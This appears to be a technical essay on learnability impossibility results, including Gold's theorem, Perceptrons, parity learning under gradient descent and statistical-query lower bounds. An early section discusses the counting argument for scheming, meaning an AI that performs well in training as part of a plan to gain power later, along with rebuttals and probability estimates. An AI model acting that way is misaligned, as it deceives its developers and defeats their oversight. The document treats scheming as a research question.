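# Learnability Impossibility Results That Have Held Up Against Neural Networks

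## Learning targets, impossibility results and counting arguments

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, linguists and computer scientists have argued that systems of this kind cannot learn certain tasks. Some of these arguments are theorems, and others are predictions based on a theorem or a count of possibilities. Many of the predictions failed once people built larger networks. Some writers now cite that record as a reason to distrust a similar-looking AI safety argument that advanced AI systems will probably end up with goals their developers did not intend.

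A learnability impossibility result is a theorem, or a prediction backed by argument, that a class of learners cannot learn a class of targets within stated limits of data, time or architecture. Many of these results have failed in practice. Do any still stand, and what follows from the ones that do?

### What a network learns

The target function is the rule that generated the training labels and that the learner should recover. For a network learning to add, the target is addition. The hypothesis space is the set of functions the learner could output. For a neural network, these are the functions it can represent with some setting of its weights.

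Nearly all modern networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The algorithm computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats, often millions of times. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

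Many functions in the hypothesis space typically fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these functions over others. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the function class, the training dynamics and the data as one coupled system. Every learner needs an inductive bias. The "no free lunch" theorems show that any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so one algorithm can outperform another on some problems only by doing worse on others.

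There are also two ways to test what a network has learned. One uses new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, such as unseen sums of four-digit numbers for a network trained to add four-digit numbers. The other uses out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution, such as sums of twenty-digit numbers. A network can be nearly perfect on the first test and fail the second completely.

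### Data, computation and architecture

Learning can be impossible for different reasons, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) criticizes informal discussion for failing to distinguish them.

A learner may have too few examples. The standard framework is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a function whose error rate is at most ε. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension d of the hypothesis space, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. When the space contains the target, the learner needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The VC dimension is n + 1 for classifiers that divide an n-dimensional space with a flat boundary, and for large networks it can far exceed the number of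 training examples.

Even when the data suffice, finding the right function may take too much computation. Most results of this sort show conditional hardness, meaning that the lower bound holds only if some unproved assumption about computation is true. The assumption is commonly that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve). Proper learning requires the learner to output a member of the target class, while improper learning allows any efficiently computable predictor. A class that is hard to learn properly may be easy to learn improperly.

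Finally, the architecture may be unable to express the target at all, in which case no amount of data or computing time will help.

Impossibility results also differ in which targets they cover. A worst-case theorem shows that every learner in some class fails on at least one target or data distribution, but it doesn't show that anyone would want to learn that target. A typical-case theorem is much stronger because it covers most targets in a class, but the functions people care about may still be exceptions.

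### The counting argument and the inductive case against it

In a counting argument, one concludes that an outcome will probably have property X because more of the possible outcomes have it. The most relevant version here, from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), concerns scheming, his term for an AI system performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. If performing well in training is a good strategy for gaining power, then a very wide range of goals would lead a system that understands its own training to perform well, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn the same reward. In that sense there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser, "hazy" counting argument more compelling, on which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up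 scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without some story about why training would avoid them all. Overall, he estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware model produced by standard training methods would be a schemer. He also warned that comparing numbers of goals can mislead by neglecting how strongly training selects among them.

The inductive case for giving counting arguments about misalignment little weight is that earlier a priori doubts about learning proved wrong. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the core of this case, Belrose and Pope (2024) keep the form of Carlsmith's argument but replace "schemer" with "network that overfits", and so reach a conclusion everyone knows to be false. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024)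 also says that the counting argument provides almost no evidence. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges argues that creationist calculations about proteins, misuses of the no-free-lunch theorems and predictions of AI doom all share the mistake of measuring how big a space is while ignoring how a search moves through it.

These writers have other objections, including that counting relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. But the historical part of their case depends on the history being accurate.

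### Predictions that failed

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) concerns a learner that receives grammatical sentences of an unknown language one at a time, and no examples marked as ungrammatical. The learner guesses the language after each sentence and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right one. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. In the proof, an adversary presents sentences from a finite part of the infinite language until the learner settles on that part, then adds a sentence from the rest of the infinite language. The adversary repeats this forever, so the learner never settles on the infinite language.

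Some linguists took Gold's theorem as support for the view that children must be born with strong constraints on grammar. Language models have since learned to write grammatical English from ordinary text, which contains hardly any sentences labeled as wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, because nobody trains a language model under its conditions. Gold required a learner to identify exactly any language in an enormous class, from sentences presented in an order chosen to mislead it.

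Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is about architecture. A single-layer perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and reports whether the total is positive. For two bits it computes the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Now take XOR, which should be positive exactly when the two bits differ. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

- b < 0
- w₁ + b > 0
- w₂ + b > 0
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

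Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b, and −b is positive. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights gets more than three of the four cases right.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes the proof about single layers from the broader claim that perceptron-like systems, even with several layers, could not tractably represent more complex functions at available scales. A network with one hidden layer can represent XOR, and multilayer networks refuted only the broader claim.

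Even with the right architecture, finding the right weights can be hard, including for very small networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that, for a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit, deciding whether any weights classify a given set of labelled examples correctly is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every case. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out that the theorem is a worst-case result and does not make every practical instance hard.

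Network size also matters. Blum and Rivest fixed it at two hidden units, and a learner that can use more can avoid their problem. With binary inputs, it can give each positive training example a hidden threshold unit that responds only to that example, and the output unit can fire whenever any hidden unit does. This makes it trivial to fit consistent data, but it doesn't establish whether the network will do well on new inputs, which many people long thought they knew.

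### The expectation of overfitting

Before deep learning, people commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples would overfit, matching the training data but failing on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, for the standard illustration, in which infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass through any given set of points, and almost all of them are wildly wrong between and beyond those points. Learning theory seemed to support this assumption because PAC guarantees become empty when the VC dimension is much larger than the sample, but an empty guarantee does not predict failure.

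Belrose and Pope work out what a literal count would predict for a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add four-digit numbers. Each of the two inputs can take 10,000 values, which gives 100 million possible pairs. The sum can take 19,999 values, from 0 to 19,998. A function from pairs to sums assigns one of the 19,999 values to each of the 100 million pairs, so there are

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

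such functions. The training set had 992 examples. Fixing the answers to those leaves 99,999,008 pairs on which a function may do anything, and so

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

functions with perfect training accuracy. Only one of them is addition. A function picked uniformly from this set would get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen sums right, by luck. The share of functions that get more than half of them right is too small for the standard high-precision software that Belrose and Pope tried; a back-of-envelope estimate puts it near one in 10^185,000,000.

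The network still generalized to the test set. Wider networks also usually generalize better than narrow ones, and never worse, provided the experimenter scales the initial weights and learning rate to suit the width, whereas the counting argument implies that they should generalize worse.

In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. They added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting "poisoned" networks reached near-perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks were usually close, in weight space, to the ones that SGD finds, so there are many bad solutions nearby that SGD avoids.

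That is strong evidence against treating SGD as a uniform draw from the functions that fit the data, but only for inputs like those in training, because the test problems were also four-digit sums.

### The 2024 intractability claim

Informal predictions have also continued to fail. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that GPT-2 could not complete the prompt "Three plus five equals" and that, they would argue, neither could any model trained only on text. GPT-3 could complete it within the year.

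In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the more ambitious claim that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how humans behave in different situations and can use any present or future machine learning method. Her task is to find a program of limited size that picks a behaviour possible for a human in the given situation. She needs only a non-negligible probability of finding a program that does non-negligibly better than chance. The researchers prove that even this is NP-hard, and conclude that the performance of current systems cannot scale up to human level.

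The proof is a reduction from a problem already known to be intractable. The problem is to decide, by drawing samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether some small program predicts the label perfectly or no small program does appreciably better than chance. If Dr. Ingenia's method worked on any source of data, one could solve this problem by running the method on the samples and checking whether it beat chance.

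Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a reply later published in the same journal, locates the flaw in the words "any source of data". The informal argument is about the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but the proof needs a method that works on every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from. Human behaviour is one highly structured case, and nobody has shown that it is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy notes that the proof's reasoning would also make a particular logic puzzle intractable merely because it belongs to a family that contains intractable puzzles.

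He also shows that the proof holds unchanged if human behaviour is replaced with the photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection that networks learned to classify in 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore proved only that some efficiently computable functions are not efficiently learnable, which had been known since the 1980s.

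Gyges treats the same paper as a counting argument because it emphasizes the roughly 10^270 situations possible in a fifteen-minute conversation, and objects that phone autocorrect also faces a vast number of possibilities yet beats chance. The objection is fair, but the formal proof is a reduction rather than a count, so Guerzhoy's diagnosis is the one that applies to it. Guerzhoy does not claim the opposite conclusion. He says a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for learners whose inductive bias happens to suit human data. He sees serious barriers to both and leaves open whether such a proof exists.

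### When a result has held up

A result has held up if it predicted what gradient-trained networks would fail to do, and if later systems still fail under its stated conditions. This criterion tests the forecast people attach to a theorem, because experiments can refute the forecast but not a valid theorem. If the criterion were whether the theorem is still true, every result above would meet it.

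Gold's theorem does not count as a result that has held up against neural networks, because its conditions never described how a network is trained. Blum and Rivest's does not count either, because it identifies no practical task on which training should fail. The expectation of overfitting was a prediction about ordinary training, but it was wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues also made a prediction about ordinary training, but their theorem does not support it.

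Minsky and Papert's result in *Perceptrons* (1969) has held up. A single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR, whatever the training method and however much data it gets. Engineers avoided this limit by adding a layer, but the result still holds for single-layer networks. The book belongs on a list of failures only if it is read more broadly, as a claim about multilayer networks too.

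## Parity of a hidden subset of bits

XOR, which a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, is the parity function on two bits. In general, a parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in a chosen subset S of the n input bits is odd or even. The learner sees random n-bit strings with their labels and has to recover the rule without being told S.

Suppose n = 4 and S contains the first and third bits. Four examples might look like this:

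| Input | Bits 1 and 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1, 0 | odd |
| 0110 | 0, 1 | odd |
| 1110 | 1, 1 | even |
| 0101 | 0, 0 | even |

Flipping any one bit in S reverses the label, so almost identical inputs often have opposite labels. Someone who knows all but one of the bits in S can still predict the label no better than by tossing a coin.

### Data and architecture are not the obstacle

A short calculation finds S. Let cᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with odd written as 1 and even as 0. The table gives:

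- c₁ + c₂ = 1
- c₂ + c₃ = 1
- c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0
- c₂ + c₄ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves c₃ = 1. The second equation then gives c₂ = 0, the first gives c₁ = 1, and the fourth gives c₄ = 0. So S contains bits 1 and 3.

Gaussian elimination finds S in roughly n³ steps. Random examples sometimes repeat information, so the learner needs a few more than n. With n + m examples, the chance that more than one subset still fits is below 1 in 2ᵐ, so with 30 bits, 40 examples identify S more than 99.9% of the time. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, put the requirement at n plus a term of order log n.

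Elimination depends on clean labels, because one wrong equation can corrupt the whole solution. Zhao notes that if a constant fraction of the labels are wrong, an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman takes time 2^O(n/log n), which is faster than trying every subset but far from polynomial. Gradient descent has trouble even when every label is correct.

A neural network can represent a parity. The parity depends only on the number of 1s among the bits in S, so a network can add up those bits and pass the total through a zigzag function. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, build such a network with a single hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units. (A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that is positive, and zero otherwise.) Good weights therefore exist, and the examples determine the answer, so the remaining question is whether gradient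 descent can find those weights.

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

It is convenient to write each bit as +1 instead of 0 and −1 instead of 1. The label is then the product of the bits in S,

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ over all i in S,

which is +1 for even and −1 for odd. Let f(x) be the network's output and let g(x) be the derivative of that output with respect to one of the weights, w. With squared loss, halved to keep the algebra tidy, training tries to minimize

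L = ½ E[(f(x) − χ_S(x))²],

where E is the average over all 2ⁿ inputs. Differentiating gives

dL/dw = E[f(x) g(x)] − E[χ_S(x) g(x)].

The term E[f(x) g(x)] does not depend on S, so the gradient depends on S only through E[χ_S(x) g(x)], the correlation between the target and the network's derivative. This correlation is the Fourier coefficient of g at S, written ĝ(S).

How large can it be? Any two different parities are uncorrelated. If S and T differ, the product χ_S χ_T is itself a parity, over the bits that belong to exactly one of them, and it equals +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. There are 2ⁿ parities, one for each subset, and also 2ⁿ inputs. The parities therefore work like a full set of perpendicular axes for functions on n bits, with the Fourier coefficients as coordinates. Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras's theorem in this space, says that the squared coordinates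 add up to the squared length:

Σ ĝ(S)² over all subsets S = E[g(x)²].

Dividing by the number of subsets gives the result:

average of ĝ(S)² = E[g(x)²] / 2ⁿ.

The derivation does not depend on what kind of network f is. Adding layers or units changes g, but its squared length is still divided among 2ⁿ possible targets.

For n = 30 there are 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. If the derivative has a mean square of 1, the typical signal about S is 1/√(2³⁰) = 1/32,768. A training algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a sampling error of about 1/√B. Reducing that error to the size of the signal requires a batch of about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, compared with the 40 examples that Gaussian elimination needed.

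A network is unlikely to have a large coefficient at the right subset by chance. If its output has a mean square of 1, at most 10,000 of the billion subsets can have a coefficient of 0.01 or more, so the chance that a random S is among them is at most about 1 in 100,000.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved this bound for the whole gradient and extended it to common classification losses. If G² is the mean squared derivative, summed over all the weights, the part of the gradient that varies with S has an average squared length of at most G²/2ⁿ.

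Parity is hard to learn even without bad local minima, which textbooks often blame for training failures. At such a minimum, every small step makes the loss worse even though better weights exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines the parity of all n bits in a tree-shaped network that has no such minima. From a point where the network has "halfway" learned the target, a downhill path still exists, but every such path has order at least n/2. Roughly, the loss along it is so flat that detecting the slope would require derivatives of about that order.

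The Parseval argument covers only the average gradient at one fixed setting of the weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this is strong evidence, but not a proof, that SGD cannot learn parity. SGD computes gradients from individual examples, and a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from a list of examples. Artificially constructed networks can exploit this with small batches, as a later section describes. The statistical-query theorems in the next section cover whole training runs for learners that see only approximate averages.

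### Experiments on large subsets

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the prediction on ordinary networks. They trained a network to predict the parity of a random subset of the d input bits. It had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent any parity on those bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and by about d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

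Abbe and Sandon posed the task with images. Each image was a 13-by-13 grid in which every square was black with probability ½, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images. The network learned to classify the training images but scored at chance on new ones. Linear algebra needs far fewer than 1,000 examples to solve for 169 unknown bits.

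A literal count of functions also predicts this overfitting for four-digit addition, where it does not occur. Unlike the count, the Parseval argument distinguishes the task a network will learn from the one it won't, because it concerns the signal that training uses.

### Sparse parities

The prospects are better when S is small. A sparse parity involves only k of the n bits. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate subsets, compared with about 10¹⁵ when S can be any subset. Parseval's identity then allows a typical signal of up to 1/√19,600 = 1/140. A batch of about 20,000 examples would reveal a signal of that size. Raising k to 10 would increase the number of candidates to about 10 billion.

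Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary training does learn sparse parities. They tried 15 network configurations, from a single neuron with a wave-shaped response to layers of 1,000 ReLU units, on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with k = 2, 3 and 4. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of initial weights, and the batch size, which ran from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 random trials. A small version of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16.

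The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the theoretical prediction of roughly nᵏ for learners limited to approximate averages. The exponent increased on larger inputs.

For most of a training run, the loss barely moved and accuracy stayed near 50%, and then the error suddenly dropped to zero. Barak and colleagues proved that, for a simplified network, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before convergence.

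The evidence is against the idea that SGD wanders at random during the flat stretch until it happens upon the right subset. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try, but in a million trials no run finished unusually early. Runs that began from the same initial weights took similar times even when trained on different examples. Widening the network should speed up a random search by allowing more guesses in parallel, but beyond a certain width training stopped getting faster.

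The network was improving even while the loss stayed flat. Consider one ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. It switches on when its inputs sum to a positive number, so its on-off state is a majority vote of the bits. The gradient for weight i depends on the correlation between this vote and the product χ_S(x) xᵢ. If bit i belongs to S, xᵢ appears twice in the product and cancels, leaving a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with smaller parities, so the weights on relevant bits get slightly larger gradients.

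With n = 51 and k = 4, the paper's formula gives a gradient of about 0.0011 in magnitude for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. The paper calls this difference a Fourier gap. Both gradients are tiny, but the relevant weights move about 16 times as fast, and the difference accumulates over many steps. The weights' distance from their starting values rose steadily while the loss stayed flat, so it could be used to track progress.

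Because one bit cancels, about nᵏ⁻¹ examples are enough to detect the gap. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the same figure in its summary of known bounds. Researchers conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded width and depth, with initial weights that favour no direction, need at least on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ steps when every step uses new examples. They have proved this only under extra assumptions, such as noise added to the exact average gradient. A variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate needs O(log n) steps, but each step uses a batch of about nᵏ⁻¹ examples.

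Finding a sparse parity therefore takes far more resources than storing it. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that a network needs only about k neurons to represent a parity once S is known. Discovering S from noisy gradients requires either many more neurons that respond in different ways or much more precise gradients. In the paper's model, the number of these distinct neurons multiplied by the number of fresh examples must reach about nᵏ⁻¹, up to logarithmic factors. A large network can therefore help find a solution that would fit in a small one.

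### Why one fixed parity can be hard

All these bounds average over many possible subsets, so they show that a learner must fail on most parities but don't rule out success on any particular one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stressed that the difficulty came from choosing S at random, and noted that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time, can learn the full parity, over all n bits. But the network in the image experiment failed even though its label was also a full parity.

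Symmetry explains why networks fail to learn parities of about half the bits. If the initial weights are independent random draws from one distribution, a fully connected network treats all input positions alike. It is then equally likely to learn the parity of any half of the bits, so if it fails on a random half, it also fails on any particular one, such as the first half. This argument does not apply to the full parity, because only one subset contains all n bits.

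Shoshani and Shamir closed part of this gap. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian initial weights, trained on the exact average gradient with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. They proved that, for any fixed parity over enough bits, the trained network will almost certainly be useless unless the number of steps, or some other parameter such as the width, is exponentially large in |S|.

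The proof again depends on a Fourier coefficient, this time of a weighted vote of the bits. The vote can correlate noticeably with the full parity when all the weights are equal, but with random Gaussian weights the mean squared coefficient is below 6e^(−|S|/4), which for 100 bits is less than one in 10 billion. The gradient is therefore negligible for almost all weights, so the weights drift at random and have little chance of reaching the rare values where the gradient is large enough to matter.

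The constants in the theorem are loose, so for typical settings it applies only from several hundred bits, while real networks fail with far fewer. The theorem also assumes a simple loss that rewards correlation with the label. For squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir have a proof only for a single neuron, and they leave ordinary SGD and other architectures open. They conjecture that parity is hard for an extremely broad class of networks.

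Whether a network can learn a high-degree parity can depend on how its weights are initialized. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the full parity perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. The same holds for almost-full parities, which leave out a constant number of bits. If the weights start from a Gaussian distribution instead, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

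In the simplest case, where the target is the parity of all the bits, a neuron with ±1 initial weights computes a sum that depends only on how many input bits disagree in sign with its weights. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity of the input, up to a sign that is constant for each neuron. The output layer therefore only has to learn to compute the parity from these sums. Gaussian weights differ in magnitude, so the sum also depends on which bits disagree.

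Abbe and colleagues tested how fragile the effect is by training networks with three hidden layers on the full parity of 50 bits. Adding Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights lowered the final accuracy. The networks still learned something when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, but on longer inputs the same noise prevented learning. The networks also failed when some of the weights were set to zero, or when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. In theory, the positive result holds with noise of order 1/n, and the negative one applies once the noise exceeds some constant. The range between them is unsettled.

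They also propose predicting such failures for other targets by comparing the gradient on the true labels with the gradient on random labels. If the two are almost identical at the initial weights, and some further conditions hold, the network's accuracy will stay at chance. Unlike the Parseval average, this test applies to a particular target and a particular way of initializing the network.

### Transformers and plain networks

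Most of the theorems concern networks with one or two layers, so a transformer might do better. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small transformers with plain fully connected networks on parities of a random half of d bits. Each model trained for up to 10,000 steps with 256 examples per step.

Both kinds of network reliably learned the parity at d = 16 from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. They had found the rule, not just memorized the examples. This is consistent with the Parseval argument, which allows success when n is small and concerns averages over all inputs, not repeated passes through a fixed training set. With ten times as much data, the plain network learned the parity at d = 22.

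At d = 18, the transformer's accuracy on new inputs fell from 76% with 8,000 training examples to 55% with 24,000 and 50% with 80,000. With 80,000 examples, it was also at chance on the training data, so its low accuracy came from not having learned anything yet, not from overfitting. When Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the data, the transformer reached 100% at d = 18 with 80,000 examples, but only 70% at d = 22 with 240,000.

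Wrong labels hurt the transformers less than the plain networks, which tended to memorize them. Longer parities hurt the transformers more than the plain networks. These differences may not come from architecture alone, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularization.

The models were small by current standards, and more training would presumably extend the range. If each added bit doubles the training required, as one would expect from the Parseval argument for large random subsets, a thousand times more training would extend the range by about ten bits.

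## Statistical-query lower bounds

The Parseval argument for parity covers a single gradient, but a training run computes thousands, each at weights that depend on earlier gradients. To rule out learning over a whole run, a proof has to limit what a learner could find out from any sequence of questions about the data. The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced for a different purpose, makes such a proof possible.

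### Learning from averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) introduced a way to design learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. The learner queries an oracle, a hypothetical intermediary with access to the data, instead of seeing individual examples. Each statistical query (SQ) consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The oracle may return any number within τ of the true average of q.

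A learner might ask for the average of x₃y to find out how strongly the third bit correlates with the label. If the true average is 0.305 and the tolerance is 0.01, the oracle can return any value from 0.295 to 0.315.

An SQ algorithm is efficient if the number of queries and 1/τ both grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and if each q is quick to compute. The definition restricts τ because estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² random examples. A tolerance of 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 examples, and an exponentially small tolerance takes exponentially many.

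Label noise is easy to correct for in averages. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the input, the correlation between the label and any function of the input is multiplied by 1 − 2η, and a learner that knows η can divide this factor out. Kearns proved that every class of targets efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from examples with random label noise. Almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable turned out to be learnable from statistical queries. The notable exception was parity, which can be learned by Gaussian elimination, but that method needs individual examples with clean labels.

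### SQ dimension and the lower bound

When labels are +1 or −1, any query splits into two parts:

E[q(x, y)] = E[g(x)] + E[h(x) y],

where g(x) is the average of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and h(x) is half their difference. The first part does not involve the target, so a learner that knows the distribution of inputs can work it out unaided. Everything the learner finds out about the target comes from the correlation E[h(x) y].

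The SQ dimension of a class is the largest number d such that the class contains d targets whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in absolute value. Different parities have zero correlation, so the class of all parities on n bits has SQ dimension 2ⁿ. For parities of exactly k bits, the SQ dimension is the number of ways to choose k bits from n.

Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 1994 that an SQ algorithm with tolerance τ needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries to learn such a class. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives a shorter proof of a slightly weaker bound, due to Szörényi. Take d nearly uncorrelated targets and a query function h whose mean square is at most 1. Suppose that m of the targets each have a correlation of at least τ with h, and let F be the sum of those m targets. Then

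E[hF] ≥ mτ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[hF]² is at most E[h²] E[F²], and so at most E[F²]. Multiplying out F² gives m squares, which average 1 each, and fewer than m² cross terms, which average at most 1/d each. Therefore

m²τ² ≤ m + m²/d, and so m ≤ 1/(τ² − 1/d).

When d is much larger than 1/τ², the right-hand side is about 1/τ². The same limit applies to targets with a correlation of −τ or below, so at most about 2/τ² targets have a correlation with h of magnitude τ or more.

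Suppose the oracle estimates every correlation as 0. This answer is within the tolerance τ for every target whose correlation with the query is at most τ in absolute value, so each query eliminates at most about 2/τ² of the d targets. Until the learner has made about dτ²/2 queries, several targets remain, and because they are nearly uncorrelated, no single output can be accurate for many of them. Adapting later queries to earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is the same.

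For parities of 100 bits, d is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. With a tolerance of 0.001, which corresponds to a million examples per query, one answer eliminates at most a million parities (Parseval's identity removes the factor of 2 here), so the learner needs around 10²⁴ queries. By contrast, there are only 19,600 parities of three bits out of 50. At a tolerance of 0.01, a single answer could in principle eliminate 10,000 of them, so the bound is no obstacle. With ten bits out of 50 and the same tolerance, the learner needs about a million queries.

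This proof compares the number of targets that are still possible with the number that one answer can eliminate. It makes no assumption about the learner's inductive bias, and it applies even if the learner has unlimited computing time between queries.

Kearns emphasized that his theorem on parity separates SQ learning from ordinary learning "with no unproven complexity assumptions", such as P ≠ NP. He draws the target parity at random and shows that the true answer to any fixed query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² across targets. An efficient SQ learner therefore fails on most parities when the inputs are uniformly random.

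The difficulty of finding the hidden subset depends on the distribution of inputs. *Lower Bounds in Statistical Query model* (Lin, 2022) describes a case in which every bit in the subset is always 1 and the other bits are random. A few examples then reveal the subset, because its bits never change.

A class can have a large SQ dimension even when a learner needs few examples. The parities on n bits have SQ dimension 2ⁿ but VC dimension only n. A small SQ dimension d guarantees that a learner can predict labels slightly better than chance. The learner can ask for the target's correlation with each of the d functions in a largest nearly uncorrelated set. At least one correlation must exceed 1/d in size, since otherwise the target could be added to the set. The learner can then predict with that function or its negative.

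### When gradient descent is an SQ algorithm

Each coordinate of a gradient is an average over examples, so an SQ learner can estimate it with a query. With squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is a correlation, as in the calculation for parity. Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, points out that the SQ model also covers a broad range of other algorithms, most notably those for convex optimization.

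Real training runs, however, use averages over finite batches, which can carry information about individual examples. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out when this matters. In their model, each step uses a fresh batch of b examples. The algorithm limits each example's contribution to every gradient coordinate to between −1 and 1, averages the contributions, and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ, with some uncertainty about which way it rounds.

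When a network trains on batches of b examples with gradients rounded to precision ρ, the rounding hides the sampling error if that error, about 1/√b, is well below ρ. More precisely, suppose the network has p weights and trains for T steps, and bρ² exceeds a constant times log(Tp/δ). Then an SQ algorithm with Tp queries of tolerance ρ/8 can do as well as the network, to within an error of δ. Every SQ lower bound therefore applies to the training run, whatever the architecture.

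In a batch of b examples, a single example can change the average gradient by about 1/b. If the gradient is rounded to a precision ρ below 1/(8b), the effect of individual examples survives the rounding. Abbe and colleagues prove that SGD on a specially built network can then imitate any learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination.

Suppose that ρ is 1/1,024, or ten bits of precision. No SQ bound holds for all networks at batch sizes below 128. The bounds do hold for batches larger than about a million times a logarithmic factor. Neither result applies to a batch of 1,000.

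The same thresholds apply when training uses the full dataset at every step, with the size of the dataset in place of b. When theorists treat full-batch gradient descent as an SQ algorithm, they usually mean descent on the exact average loss over the whole distribution, with some rounding or added noise.

An unconditional bound for SGD is probably out of reach. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) point out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* that SGD can simulate any polynomial-time learner on a network chosen for that purpose, so proving that it fails on every network would also prove P ≠ NP. For ordinary networks and small batches, the SQ bounds therefore predict SGD's limits without proving them. The predictions held up well in Barak and colleagues' experiments on sparse parity, some of which used batches of a single example.

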